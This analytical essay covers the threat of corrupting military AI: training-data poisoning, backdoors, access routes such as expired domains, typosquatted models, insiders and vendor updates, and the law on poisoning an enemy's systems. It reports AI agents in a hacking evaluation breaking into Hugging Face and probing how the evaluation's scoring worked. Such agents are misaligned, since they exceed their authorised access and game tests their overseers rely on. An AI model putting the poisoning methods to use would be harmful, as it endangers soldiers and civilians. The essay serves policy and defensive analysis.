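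He still has two good replies. The first is that cyber hygiene at the Pentagon does not protect against a doctored web page that a supplier collected two years earlier.

Sources disagree about how hard it is to repair a corrupted model. After an ordinary intrusion, engineers can often restore the altered files from a backup, but if a model was poisoned during training, every backup of the finished model is poisoned too. Hershkovitz describes the existing remedies, such as pruning parts of a model or making it unlearn something, as immature and costly. Zhang and colleagues call it "often trivial" to update a model against an attack once somebody has detected it. Both may be right about their own cases. The RAND team knew what the reflectors looked like and could train on examples of them, but the owner of a backdoored model may not know what the trigger looks like.

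The claim that the threat is "not new in kind" is mostly right about how a hacker gets in, and it gives armies a sensible place to start. It is much less convincing about public data and about repairing a poisoned model.

### Errors that need no enemy

The simplest sceptical argument is that AI systems and their users already make deadly mistakes without a cyberattack. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to the official investigation, as retold by Zhang and colleagues, the software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. The camera did not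 detect her until two seconds before impact.

The models in RAND's experiments made many errors even without being attacked. The voice model failed to identify 18% of speakers before any interference, and the most sophisticated attack raised that figure by 12 percentage points. One of the vision models often mistook the unmarked Jeep for a building. In war, outdated records and haste cause further errors. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame human analysts for the Minab strike, and the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo also arose without enemy interference.

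Suppose a targeting staff relies on 10,000 AI readings in a campaign. Ordinary problems such as outdated maps make 2% of them, or 200, wrong, and an enemy plants five more errors. Reducing the ordinary errors by a tenth would remove 20 misreadings, four times as many as a perfect defence against corruption. With numbers like these, a general with a limited budget should spend it on updating maps rather than on preventing corruption.

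The reply is that the errors an enemy causes are not a random sample. Alhajjar (2022) observes in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that designers of machine learning did not have intelligent opponents in mind. Most of the 200 ordinary errors may concern empty sheds or trucks that nobody was going to attack, but the enemy will try to place his five where they do the most harm.

Ordinary safeguards work less well against deliberate corruption than against accidental error. If the staff acts only when two independent sources agree, and each is wrong 2% of the time, both will be wrong in at most 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases, or four in 10,000. But if an enemy has planted errors affecting five of those 10,000 cases in a record on which both sources depend, the sources will be wrong together and all five errors will survive the check. An army that greatly reduced its ordinary errors could therefore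 find that corruption caused more than half of those that remained. However, an outdated record that both sources share does the same damage, so the sceptic can fairly answer that shared records need attention whether or not an enemy is involved.

The line between human and machine error is also not always clear. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* suggests that separating the two may be a mistake, because targeting systems shape how people process intelligence.

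Much of the spending would go to measures that reduce misreadings from both ordinary error and cyberattack, such as dating every record, checking it against a truly independent second source, and giving officers more time. An army has to choose between the two problems only for a few measures, such as searching a model for backdoors, which does little about an old map. The argument from ordinary error is persuasive about what to fund first, but it doesn't justify leaving corruption out of the budget.

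### What would change a sceptic's mind

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is gathering evidence that both sides lack. DARPA's *SABER*, a page describing its programme to test battlefield AI, states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Sceptics can cite that sentence, but the page also describes the risks as "largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm in battle.

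DARPA's SABER programme will assemble a team of attackers to test self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. It should last about two years, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Its rules address several of RAND's objections. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the attackers will receive different amounts of information in different tests. They must deal with several sensors at once, including cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle and a thermal camera on the drone. Bidders who specialise in hacking are welcome, so the tests could cover the network attacks that RAND left out.

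The sceptical case would be weaker if attackers with limited information caused a misreading they had chosen in advance, with every sensor running, at a lower cost than jamming or smoke. If they succeeded only with a full copy of the model and weeks of undisturbed access, the case would be stronger than it was in 2022. Either result would apply only loosely to Maven, which uses databases and documents as well as sensors.

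If a well-defended organisation followed all the usual security rules and still installed a poisoned model, that would count against the claim that the threat is nothing new in kind. To test whether misreadings come from ordinary error, investigators would need to rerun a large number of real ones on a clean copy of the system with clean data and see how many an enemy caused. Armies would have to keep the exact version of the model and the records as they stood when somebody made the decision. Without such an audit, the fact that inquiries keep blaming old data is weak evidence that nobody tampered with it.

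## The case for corrupting an enemy's AI, and the legal objections

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, recommends that the United States secretly poison the data behind the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia during peacetime, so that their systems misread the battlefield later. He makes the case in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an essay for Articles of War, West Point's online forum on the law of war. The essay gives his personal view, not the army's.

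### Conti's proposal

One of Conti's examples is a drone that picks out enemy vehicles. If somebody has falsified its training data, it may misidentify American ones. He writes that such poisoning would make a misreading statistically more likely, especially alongside camouflage and decoys, but would not guarantee one.

He sees two advantages in poisoning, and Hershkovitz, as a defender, fears both. Poisoning a system costs far less than finding and undoing it. It also makes officers distrust their own software, and those who keep trusting it get worse results.

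Conti expects China and Russia to check their datasets and monitor their models, so he favours slow, cumulative distortions, backdoors and, above all, a human agent inside the enemy's programme. He considers using an agent the most effective method and the riskiest. In support, he cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's figure that over 90% of Chinese students who come to the United States for AI doctorates stay there after graduating. This doesn't help his case much, since graduates who stay in the United States are not working in Chinese military laboratories.

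Conti finds legal authority in Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. In his paraphrase, covert action means activity intended to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without open acknowledgement of the American role. The president must approve it in a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress. An intelligence agency would lead and the Pentagon would provide technical skills, much as the military supported the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Conti also relies on a Pentagon intelligence manual, which he reads as permitting such work although it names no particular cyber techniques. He cites no official document that adopts data poisoning as an American method, so his essay is evidence of one officer's view of the law, not of US doctrine.

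Title 50 also determines only which US officials may approve the operation. A presidential finding can't make an operation against China lawful under international law, because a state's own statutes don't change its obligations to other states.

Conti accepts that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, does not bind a peacetime operation. He would follow three of its principles anyway, to protect America's legitimacy and reputation:

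- **Distinction** means aiming only at military targets. He would corrupt a model that identifies military vehicles and leave alone any system that supports civilian infrastructure.
- **Proportionality** rules out an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. He would design triggers that work only in narrowly defined military situations.
- **Necessity**, as he uses it, means that the operation must bring a concrete military advantage. He finds one in the enemy's poorer decisions.

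An opinion article in Defense News called in March 2025 for an American doctrine of "AI counter measures" against China. The idea is based on chaff, the strips of aluminium foil that blinded German radar with false echoes in the Second World War. The article suggests that the United States could give its weapons names with thousands of unrelated meanings and fill the web with matching material, so that Chinese systems retrieve useless information. But most of its examples are keyword searches, and a modern language model can usually tell from context whether a name refers to a fighter aircraft or a film star. Anything published to confuse Chinese models would also end up in the training data of American ones.

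### Misfires as a benefit

Conti acknowledges that his plan has risks. Adversaries could poison American systems in return, and he thinks the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a corrupted enemy system killed civilians, the enemy might blame the United States, especially if it found traces of the interference. Poisoning could also weaken trust in AI around the world. He believes that protecting national security and the lives of American troops justifies these risks, provided the poisoning is carefully targeted and subject to legal oversight.

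Conti's argument contains a deeper conflict. When he explains how poisoning helps even against an enemy who ignores the law, he counts misfires and miscalculations among the gains. He also expects some enemies to keep using a damaged system as long as it still destroys things. But misfires can hurt civilians, and his own use of proportionality obliges planners to avoid those that do. A narrow trigger would reduce this conflict but not remove it, because a weapon that passes over an American tank may hit something else.

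Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, doubts that anyone can confine the damage to military systems. In his article for the Lieber Institute, he contrasts data poisoning with contaminating the petrol for an armoured vehicle, which has limited consequences for civilians. Corrupted data in a shared dataset may reach a hospital or an aid agency that nobody meant to harm.

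The strength of White's objection to Conti depends on how the data is corrupted. An agent inside one weapons programme could perhaps corrupt a dataset that has no other use, but someone who plants falsehoods on the public web, as the Defense News article suggests, can't control who collects them. Conti's version of distinction therefore works only if the attacker knows where the data will go.

### The rules in peacetime

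According to HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, general international law covers states' dealings with each other, human rights law protects people in peacetime, and humanitarian law protects them during armed conflict. White thinks the real problem is timing, because most poisoning takes place before a war and humanitarian law does not apply retroactively when the harm appears later.

Two general rules might still forbid it. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states, and customary law prohibits intervention, which means coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. In a 2024 summary of their research for Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen apply both rules to sabotage of the data China uses to develop AI. They conclude that data poisoning would be unlikely to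 amount to force, and that whether it amounted to intervention would depend on its purpose. Corrupting data to dictate China's decisions might be coercion, but a carefully limited operation might not be. They compare sabotage with espionage, which is not in itself unlawful under international law.

Corn and Jensen add that they are not advocating such operations, but they show that states have long carried out similar ones. By their account, the United States let the Soviet Union acquire sabotaged software in the early 1980s, and that software eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. They also mention Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Many lawyers argue that Stuxnet was a use of force, but no state has said so.

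Corn and Jensen's analysis concerns slowing down research, which doesn't kill anyone. It does much less to justify corrupting a targeting system so that it misreads a convoy or an airliner. They accept that some cyber sabotage could amount to force, and an operation designed to make an air defence battery fire on the wrong aircraft would be far more likely to qualify than one that spoils a laboratory's dataset.

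An article on Lawfare identifies a gap in peacetime law. The existing tests require either demonstrable harm or coercive interference, so they don't cover a state that has only gained unauthorised access to another's AI training infrastructure. Poisoned data can easily fall into this gap because it may do no visible harm for years. Human rights law may restrain a state that can foresee damage to civilian systems, White writes, but it focuses on individual victims and applies only weakly to what a state does abroad.

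White proposes to fill the gap with the Martens Clause, which first appeared in a treaty in 1899. It provides that where no treaty rule covers a case, people are still protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Applying the clause to poisoning would mean considering whether the corrupter could foresee harm to civilians, whether civilians depend on the data for something essential, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. White concedes that, on the orthodox view, the clause does not apply in peacetime, like the rest of the law of war, and that even if it did, it would supply no detailed rules or means of enforcement. A government lawyer could use it to argue against an operation, but could not point to a settled prohibition.

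Major Emily Bobenrieth, another US Army lawyer, is less troubled by gaps in the law. In *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025), she reports that a panel of experts thought AI makes existing duties more complex without changing how the law applies. They thought the open question was whether states will work out careful procedures for following it. White counts Bobenrieth among those who have found a gap, though the panel concluded nearly the opposite. White and the panel can both be right, because the panel discussed AI-assisted cyber operations in wartime and White is concerned with the years before a war.

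One duty does begin before a war. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful to use. Buchan (2026) argues that such reviews can help commanders learn how to use complex technologies such as AI lawfully. A state that treated its poisoning tool as a weapon would have to review it before use. Although the United States has not joined the treaty, its own policy requires a review of cyber weapons. But Bobenrieth notes that the Pentagon's law of war manual does not class every cyber capability as a weapon, and the rest may not get the same review. A poisoning operation that consisted of a few false labels might well not get that review.

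### When corruption counts as an attack

Once a war has begun, the legality of an operation depends heavily on whether it is an "attack". Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Changing a label in a dataset isn't violent, so lawyers consider its consequences. According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding study by international experts, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or damage objects. Under the Pentagon's manual, the test is instead whether the effects would count as a use of force if a physical weapon had caused them.

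The *Tallinn Manual* experts disagreed about whether an operation that only stops something from working causes damage. Bobenrieth reports that most of them would call it damage only if the repair required new physical parts. By that standard, a corrupted model is not damaged, because its owner can repair it by retraining. The corruption then counts as an attack only if it leads to violence.

A state that corrupts an enemy's targeting system has heavier duties if the operation legally counts as an attack. It must check that the target is military, take every feasible precaution to limit harm to civilians, and hold back if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. It therefore has to estimate how many civilians the corrupted system might kill. If the operation falls short of an attack, the state must still take constant care to spare civilians and must not direct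 the operation against them, but it does not have to estimate civilian deaths or weigh them against the military gain.

The fullest treatment comes from a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, who covers both camouflage and corruption. His answer depends on what the state behind the interference wants and foresees:

- If it wants the enemy's system to fire on the enemy's own troops or on civilians, the interference is an attack.
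- If it only wants the enemy to waste ammunition, or to suffer more errors of any kind, the interference is an attack when someone could reasonably foresee the resulting harm.
- If it only wants its own forces to go unnoticed, the interference is normally not an attack, since the enemy's system becomes less violent. On a broader reading, seriously weakening an enemy's military capacity would be enough.

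The wasted-ammunition case has a precedent in the Second World War, when the British fed Germany false intelligence that led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes the British wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets, not to destroy English homes. Under his test, their good intentions would not settle the matter if they could foresee where the bombs would fall.

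Kwik's test is stricter than the one in the *Oslo Manual*, another non-binding expert study, from 2020. Under that manual, a hacker takes on an attacker's duties if they intend the system to strike indiscriminately, but not if they merely foresee that it will. Kwik thinks foresight should be enough, because the system's owner often has no way to discover the interference before people die.

Under his approach, a backdoor is the interference most likely to count as an attack, because it lets the corrupter choose when and where the error appears. Ordinary poisoning is less likely to count, since the corrupter can seldom predict how the owner will use the finished model. The narrow triggers that Conti recommends to protect civilians would therefore bring more legal duties than a cruder operation that made the model worse overall. A government that wanted to avoid those duties would have a reason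 to choose the method that endangers more people.

### Pretending to be a civilian

Deceiving an enemy is lawful in war, and armies may use decoys, false radio messages and camouflage. The exception is perfidy. Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming the law's protection and then betraying the enemy's trust, for example by pretending to surrender or posing as a civilian.

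A corrupted classifier can make an army truck disappear from the screen or appear as a civilian vehicle. Either way nobody fires at the truck, but only the false civilian label exploits a legal protection. Kwik points out that a state using camouflage may not know which label the enemy's system displays, since it can only see that nobody shoots. A state that planted false labels in the training data would find it harder to claim it didn't know, because it chose the label.

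Lawyers disagree about whether fooling a machine is enough for perfidy. In 2024 Kwik preferred to read the rule as protecting human beings, because a machine only executes its programming. He thought the case for perfidy would be stronger if the software led a human operator to call off a strike. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026), which he wrote with White and Dora Velenczei, a doctoral researcher at Monash University, takes a broader view. It describes a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits the codes of a medical transport. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as protected and withholds fire, and the convoy then releases armed drones that kill the defenders. The article would treat this as perfidy even though no person was deceived, because the software was applying the law on its owner's behalf.

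They argue that if deceiving software were lawful, then the more faithfully an army programmed its systems to spare ambulances, the easier those systems would be to exploit. Armies would have an incentive to make their software ignore protective signals, which would endanger real ambulances. Treating such deception as unlawful seems the better reading of a rule meant to keep those signals believable. However, the rule requires deliberate bad faith by people, and the treaty version covers only deception that leads to death, injury or capture. Deception that merely lets trucks drive past unharmed would not meet that condition.

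### A worked case

Suppose Arden and Belmar are hostile neighbours. Two years before they go to war, Arden's intelligence service adds falsely labelled pictures to the data a Belmar company uses to train a vehicle classifier. The classifier scores each vehicle from 0 to 1, and the system using it reports anything above 0.7 as military. Arden's army trucks would normally score about 0.9, and farm lorries between 0.1 and 0.5. The false labels lower the army trucks' score to about 0.45, so the system reports them as civilian, as Arden intended.

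In the second week of the war, Belmar's officers notice that army trucks are getting through, and they lower the threshold to 0.4. The system now reports Arden's trucks as military again, but it also flags any farm lorry that scores above 0.4. That night Belmar's artillery hits a line of lorries carrying families, and 30 people die.

| Reading of the law | Is Arden's corruption an attack? | Who answers for the deaths? |
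|---|---|---|
| It is an ordinary ruse | No | Belmar, if it neglected feasible precautions |
| *Oslo Manual* | Only if Arden intended strikes on civilians or indiscriminate strikes | Belmar as the attacker. Arden may have failed to take constant care if it foresaw the harm |
| Kwik's test | Only if Arden could reasonably foresee the harm | Possibly both, or Belmar alone if the harm was unforeseeable |
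| Weakening an enemy's forces is enough | Yes, if the loss of capacity was serious | Belmar for its own strike. Arden too, if it ignored harm to civilians that it should have expected |
| Humanitarian law starts with the war | No, because Arden acted in peacetime | Belmar under humanitarian law. Arden only under the weaker peacetime rules |

Belmar appears in every row because its gunners fired. Even if Arden broke the law, that would not release Belmar from its own duties. But civilian deaths alone don't prove that Belmar broke the law. The treaty obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, as ICT4Peace explains in its analysis of strikes on data centres. Belmar's officers had a clear warning that the classifier was unreliable, and they responded by making it flag more vehicles. If they did so without testing the new threshold on farm lorries, they were probably careless.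 Bobenrieth's panel thought that commanders must watch for signs that an AI system is malfunctioning and decide in real time whether they can still use it lawfully. Commanders can also face criminal charges for subordinates' violations that they knew or should have known about.

Arden's lawyers would stress that an officer in Belmar chose to lower the threshold. Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik, raises this problem for decision-support systems, where a person decides whether to act on the corrupted advice. He suggests asking whether the person acted reasonably in following the advice and whether the corrupter could foresee it. An engineer could probably have told Arden that people adjust a system that keeps missing things. But Kwik's standard for foreseeable harm is demanding. In one of his examples, a system is poisoned to make it more aggressive,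 and the enemy will use it a month later at times of its own choosing. He considers even that harm too uncertain for the poisoning to count as an attack. Under his test, Arden would most likely not have an attacker's duties for an operation carried out two years before the war.

Perfidy doesn't change who is responsible for the harm to the families. If the AI misread Arden's trucks as civilian, and soldiers inside used that error to get close to Belmar's troops and kill them, Arden may well have committed perfidy against those troops. But the families in the lorries would still be victims of a separate strike, which Arden neither ordered nor wanted.

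Arden's legal position depends heavily on its having planted the pictures in peacetime, though the timing hardly matters for Belmar's. If Arden had planted them during the war, it would have owed civilians constant care from the start, whether or not the corruption was an attack. Because it acted earlier, the gap White describes applies. If Belmar had taken every feasible precaution and still hit the lorries, 30 people would have died, possibly without either state violating humanitarian law.

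A backdoor would narrow the gap. Suppose Arden had trained Belmar's model to respond to a roof marking, then painted that marking on its own trucks after the war began. Humanitarian law would apply to the painting, as an act of war, even though Arden had planted the backdoor earlier. One could also argue that a state that plants a dangerous fault in an enemy's system continues to endanger civilians until it discloses the fault. Kwik asks whether a state that corrupts training data stays in control for the system's whole life, but he doesn't adopt that broad a view. Few governments would welcome a duty to reveal their own sabotage.

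Arden might also have left the work to a criminal hacking group. It would then be legally responsible for the group's actions only if it had enough control over the group. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), discussing armed groups, explains that the International Court of Justice requires effective control, while the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control, a looser test.

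Any of these claims against Arden would need evidence, and Belmar would hold most of it. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technical traces, because a backdoor that makes the system target a particular type of civilian vehicle is unlikely to be a side effect. But Belmar, as the system's owner, is probably the only party able to examine it, and it has an obvious interest in blaming sabotage for its own officers' carelessness.

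## Can an attacker reach the model or its data?

There is no publicly confirmed case of an enemy corrupting a military AI model in wartime. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an army would want to hide any corruption it found and couldn't report any it missed. The public evidence about access comes from civilian systems, research and a secret attack on a uranium plant.

An attacker could take any of six routes. The ratings below are rough judgements about a military target. Precision is how closely the attacker can control the misreading. Lead time is how long before the decisive moment the attacker must act.

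| Route | Access needed | Precision | Lead time | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | The ability to publish | Low, except on obscure subjects | Months or years through training, days through live web search | Yes, with propaganda and chatbots |
| Shared datasets and open models | A free account, an expired web domain or stolen credentials | High if the target installs an altered model, lower through a dataset | Months, until the target adopts the file | Shown in research |
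| Labelling contractors and insiders | A job on the project, or a recruit who has one | Low for one labeller, high for an engineer | At least one round of training | An insider has disrupted commercial training |
| Updates from the vendor | Control of the vendor's training, or a break-in there | Very high | Until the next version passes its tests | Argued over in court, with no known case |
| Field data used for retraining | Control over what enemy sensors record | Moderate | Weeks or months, possibly during the war | With a public chatbot, but no known military case |
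| Intrusion into a network or database | A working break-in and permission to change records | Very high | Long preparation, then immediate effect | Yes, with industrial machinery |

Most of the easy ways to reach a model or its data are poorly suited to causing a specific error. Although anyone can publish a web page, very few people could use one to make a particular radar model misread a particular airliner.

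### Public web pages

The best-known attempt to influence AI through the open web is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect the operators are targeting the software that collects pages for AI companies.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, questioned ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. That August a study of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited a site in the network.

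The two teams asked the chatbots different kinds of questions. NewsGuard tested claims that it knew the network was pushing, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it, so its figure is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see. The teams also disagree about the cause. The academic researchers found the citations mostly on subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered, and concluded that the chatbots were using whatever sources existed. In their view, Russia had not successfully groomed the models.

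Both audits examined answers, which can come from a live web search as well as from training. Another audit examined the training material itself. *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, an opinion article by the analyst Mark Ginsberg in Breaking Defense, reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI companies draw on. The lab found Pravda material, as well as content from the Russian broadcaster RT and from Glassbridge, an influence operation close to the Chinese government. When prompted, a major open model reproduced some of this content almost word for word.

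The propaganda has reached both the data models are trained on and the data they consult when answering. Its effect through training lasts longer, since a model keeps what it has learned. But a page's presence in an enormous archive doesn't show how often a model will repeat it to users who haven't gone looking for it. Audits of chatbot answers are better evidence of that.

Ginsberg says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered this problem in its own systems. It could have, since the commercial language models on its GenAI.mil platform learn partly from public text, according to ExecutiveGov. A planted story would work best on a subject with few other sources, and wars produce many such subjects. Ginsberg notes that Iran shut down its internet in January 2026, that Israel restricts reporters' access to Gaza, and that the US government has pressed satellite companies to publish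 fewer images. These measures reduce public information about the places where an army may later ask a language model who lives in a village or which militia controls a road, though they do not themselves corrupt an AI system.

An attacker who wants more control can exploit the way developers collect data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker using the expired-domain trick Hershkovitz describes could have bought enough domains for about $60 to control 0.01% of an image dataset with 400 million entries, or 40,000 images. They also noticed that Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time a false edit to land just before a page is copied. The edit stays in the copy even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later.

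The attacker still doesn't know who will train on the copy, or when. If the attacker starts only after war looks likely, the other side's models may have already finished training. The attacker could then target only live search and other data the models consult.

### Shared libraries and the Hugging Face breach

Anyone with an account can upload a model to the largest public library of ready-made models, which is run by the company Hugging Face. In 2023 the French firm Mithril Security altered an open language model so that it gave a false answer about who first walked on the moon. The altered model otherwise behaved much like the original. The firm then uploaded it to the library under a name one letter different from the real developer's.

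This gives an attacker precise control over what the file contains but almost no control over who installs it. A careful military supplier would download the file from the real developer's page. To reach that supplier, the attacker would have to replace the genuine file, which requires the developer's credentials or a break-in at the library itself.

Such a break-in occurred in July 2026, though the intruders were AI agents rather than an enemy state. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of these agents, which are models that use software tools and carry out long tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before OpenAI acknowledged its part, describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. Stolen credentials are worrying because the right one would let an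 intruder change what other people download from the library.

Nobody has published evidence that the agents altered any hosted model or dataset. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications). It later issued a longer post-mortem (Fortune, 2026). According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company found that no unauthorised code change or software package had gone out to users, and that the machines it examined had written nothing to its databases.

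Dubach warns against reading too much into this. Finding that no altered package went out does not show that the intruder could not have sent one, and a search of some machines provides no evidence about the rest. OpenAI (2026) said that it had brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done inside both companies' networks. Using outside advisers is better than relying on the two companies alone, although OpenAI chose them.

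Another reason to think the library is intact is that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, according to METR, a research organisation that assesses AI models and investigated the agents' behaviour. Altering somebody's vision model would not have helped with that. The breach is good evidence that an intruder can get deep inside a supplier on which much of the industry depends, but it does not suggest that anyone has used such access to corrupt a model. A state that wanted to plant a backdoor would presumably have taken more care to avoid detection.

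### People who handle the data, and enemies who appear in it

Hershkovitz lists labelling among the weak points because developers often hand it to large numbers of outside workers. But a single labeller has limited power. Suppose a contractor labels 500 of 100,000 radar tracks and deliberately gets all of them wrong. If nobody checks, 0.5% of the labels are false. If three people instead label each track as civilian or hostile and the majority decides, a false label survives only if at least one of the two honest labellers makes the same mistake. If each of them errs independently 2% of the time, the chance is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, so about 20 of the 500 false labels survive.

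An engineer who runs the training can do much more, since no second engineer checks every change. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of one of its AI models. The company said its commercial models were unaffected, and public accounts describe disruption, not a model taught to misread its inputs. Still, a junior employee had enough access to damage a large company's training run, so Conti's preference for a human agent over a purely technical attack makes sense. But a spy service has to recruit or place that agent years before the target model exists, and in a classified programme the agent also needs a clearance.

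An enemy can corrupt training data without an agent inside the army if the army trains its models on what its own sensors record. ExecutiveGov cites an example from West Point's Modern War Institute in which an enemy changes how its vehicles look in the images used for training. The enemy doesn't choose the labels, so it has to deceive the people who do. It might drive rocket launchers under the canvas covers of grain lorries for several months, somewhere it knows drones are watching. If analysts label the vehicles as lorries and the army retrains its model on the footage, the model learns to associate the launcher's outline with civilian traffic.

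This method is slow and uncertain. The enemy has to guess which footage the army will keep, and one launch from under the canvas could lead analysts to correct every label. But the enemy can begin after the fighting starts, and a force that retrains every month gives it twelve chances a year. The nearest public case is Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which learned from its users. Language models could become more vulnerable to this method if they are trained on the armies' own reports. According to Ginsberg, the Pentagon announced in March 2026 that it was exploring training on classified data.

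### What a vendor can change after delivery

The company that trains a model can corrupt it more thoroughly than anyone else, and an intruder or a recruited employee inside that company has the same power. American courts spent much of 2026 on the related question of whether a vendor can still alter a model once the military has it.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company, justified the designation in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model could contain hidden backdoors. *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* (Batt,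 2026) reports that at a hearing that month the Pentagon stressed developers' "privileged access" to deployed models, which it said need "constant tuning". Anthropic replied that it could not alter them.

Anthropic won on the technical point. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, records that the government offered nothing to rebut the company's evidence. That evidence came from Anthropic's head of public-sector business, who is not neutral, but the Pentagon runs the systems in question and could have contradicted him. He says Anthropic hands over a finished model and afterwards cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The model also doesn't change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces it completely, and the Pentagon and outside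 cloud providers test the new one before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers.

The government's argument shifted as the case went on. On 17 March Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger in updates. By the summer government lawyers were saying that the Pentagon's true concern was a "poisoned" new version of Claude, not real-time access.

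That is a more plausible threat. The judge accepted that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip an unwanted function into an update undetected, but found no reason to believe that Anthropic would do so, and no feature of its technology that made it riskier than other vendors' models. The court held that the designation was unlawful and amounted to retaliation for the company's public criticism.

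On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result by two votes to one in a case about a parallel designation under a different statute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

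Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two statutes. The one in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority did not read the Washington statute as requiring a bad motive. The judges wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They counted the restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude as manipulation. The ruling is not a finding of corruption, because such restrictions make a model refuse a task rather than report a school as a barracks.

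On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The designation upheld in Washington stays in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

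The arrangement described in the California order both helps and hinders a foreign intruder. Breaking in at the vendor would give the intruder access to the whole training process. But the intruder would have to finish before a release and get the fault through the customer's tests, and could not adjust it afterward if the war took an unexpected turn. These limits depend on how the military receives the model. If an army sends its questions to a model on the vendor's servers, the vendor, or someone hiding in its network, could substitute another model at any time.

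### Breaking into an isolated system

The strongest evidence that an attacker can reach a closely guarded system and make it display false information comes from before modern AI. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium plant at Natanz. The plant kept its control computers off the internet, so the worm travelled on removable drives, which contractors probably carried in. It spread to many computers elsewhere but did damage only where it found the particular arrangement of industrial controllers it was built for.

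At Natanz, the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges run at harmful speeds, and an earlier version closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges. The operators saw normal readings because the worm had recorded the plant's signals during normal operation and played them back. Iran seems to have lost about 1,000 centrifuges.

The false readings were equivalent to corrupting the data an AI model consults, although no AI model was involved. If Iran had used a sound AI model to monitor the plant, the model would have received the same recorded signals and detected no problem. Isolating the plant's network didn't protect it, because people still had to bring in files and equipment. Military AI systems also need new maps, models and software, whether or not their networks are connected to the outside.

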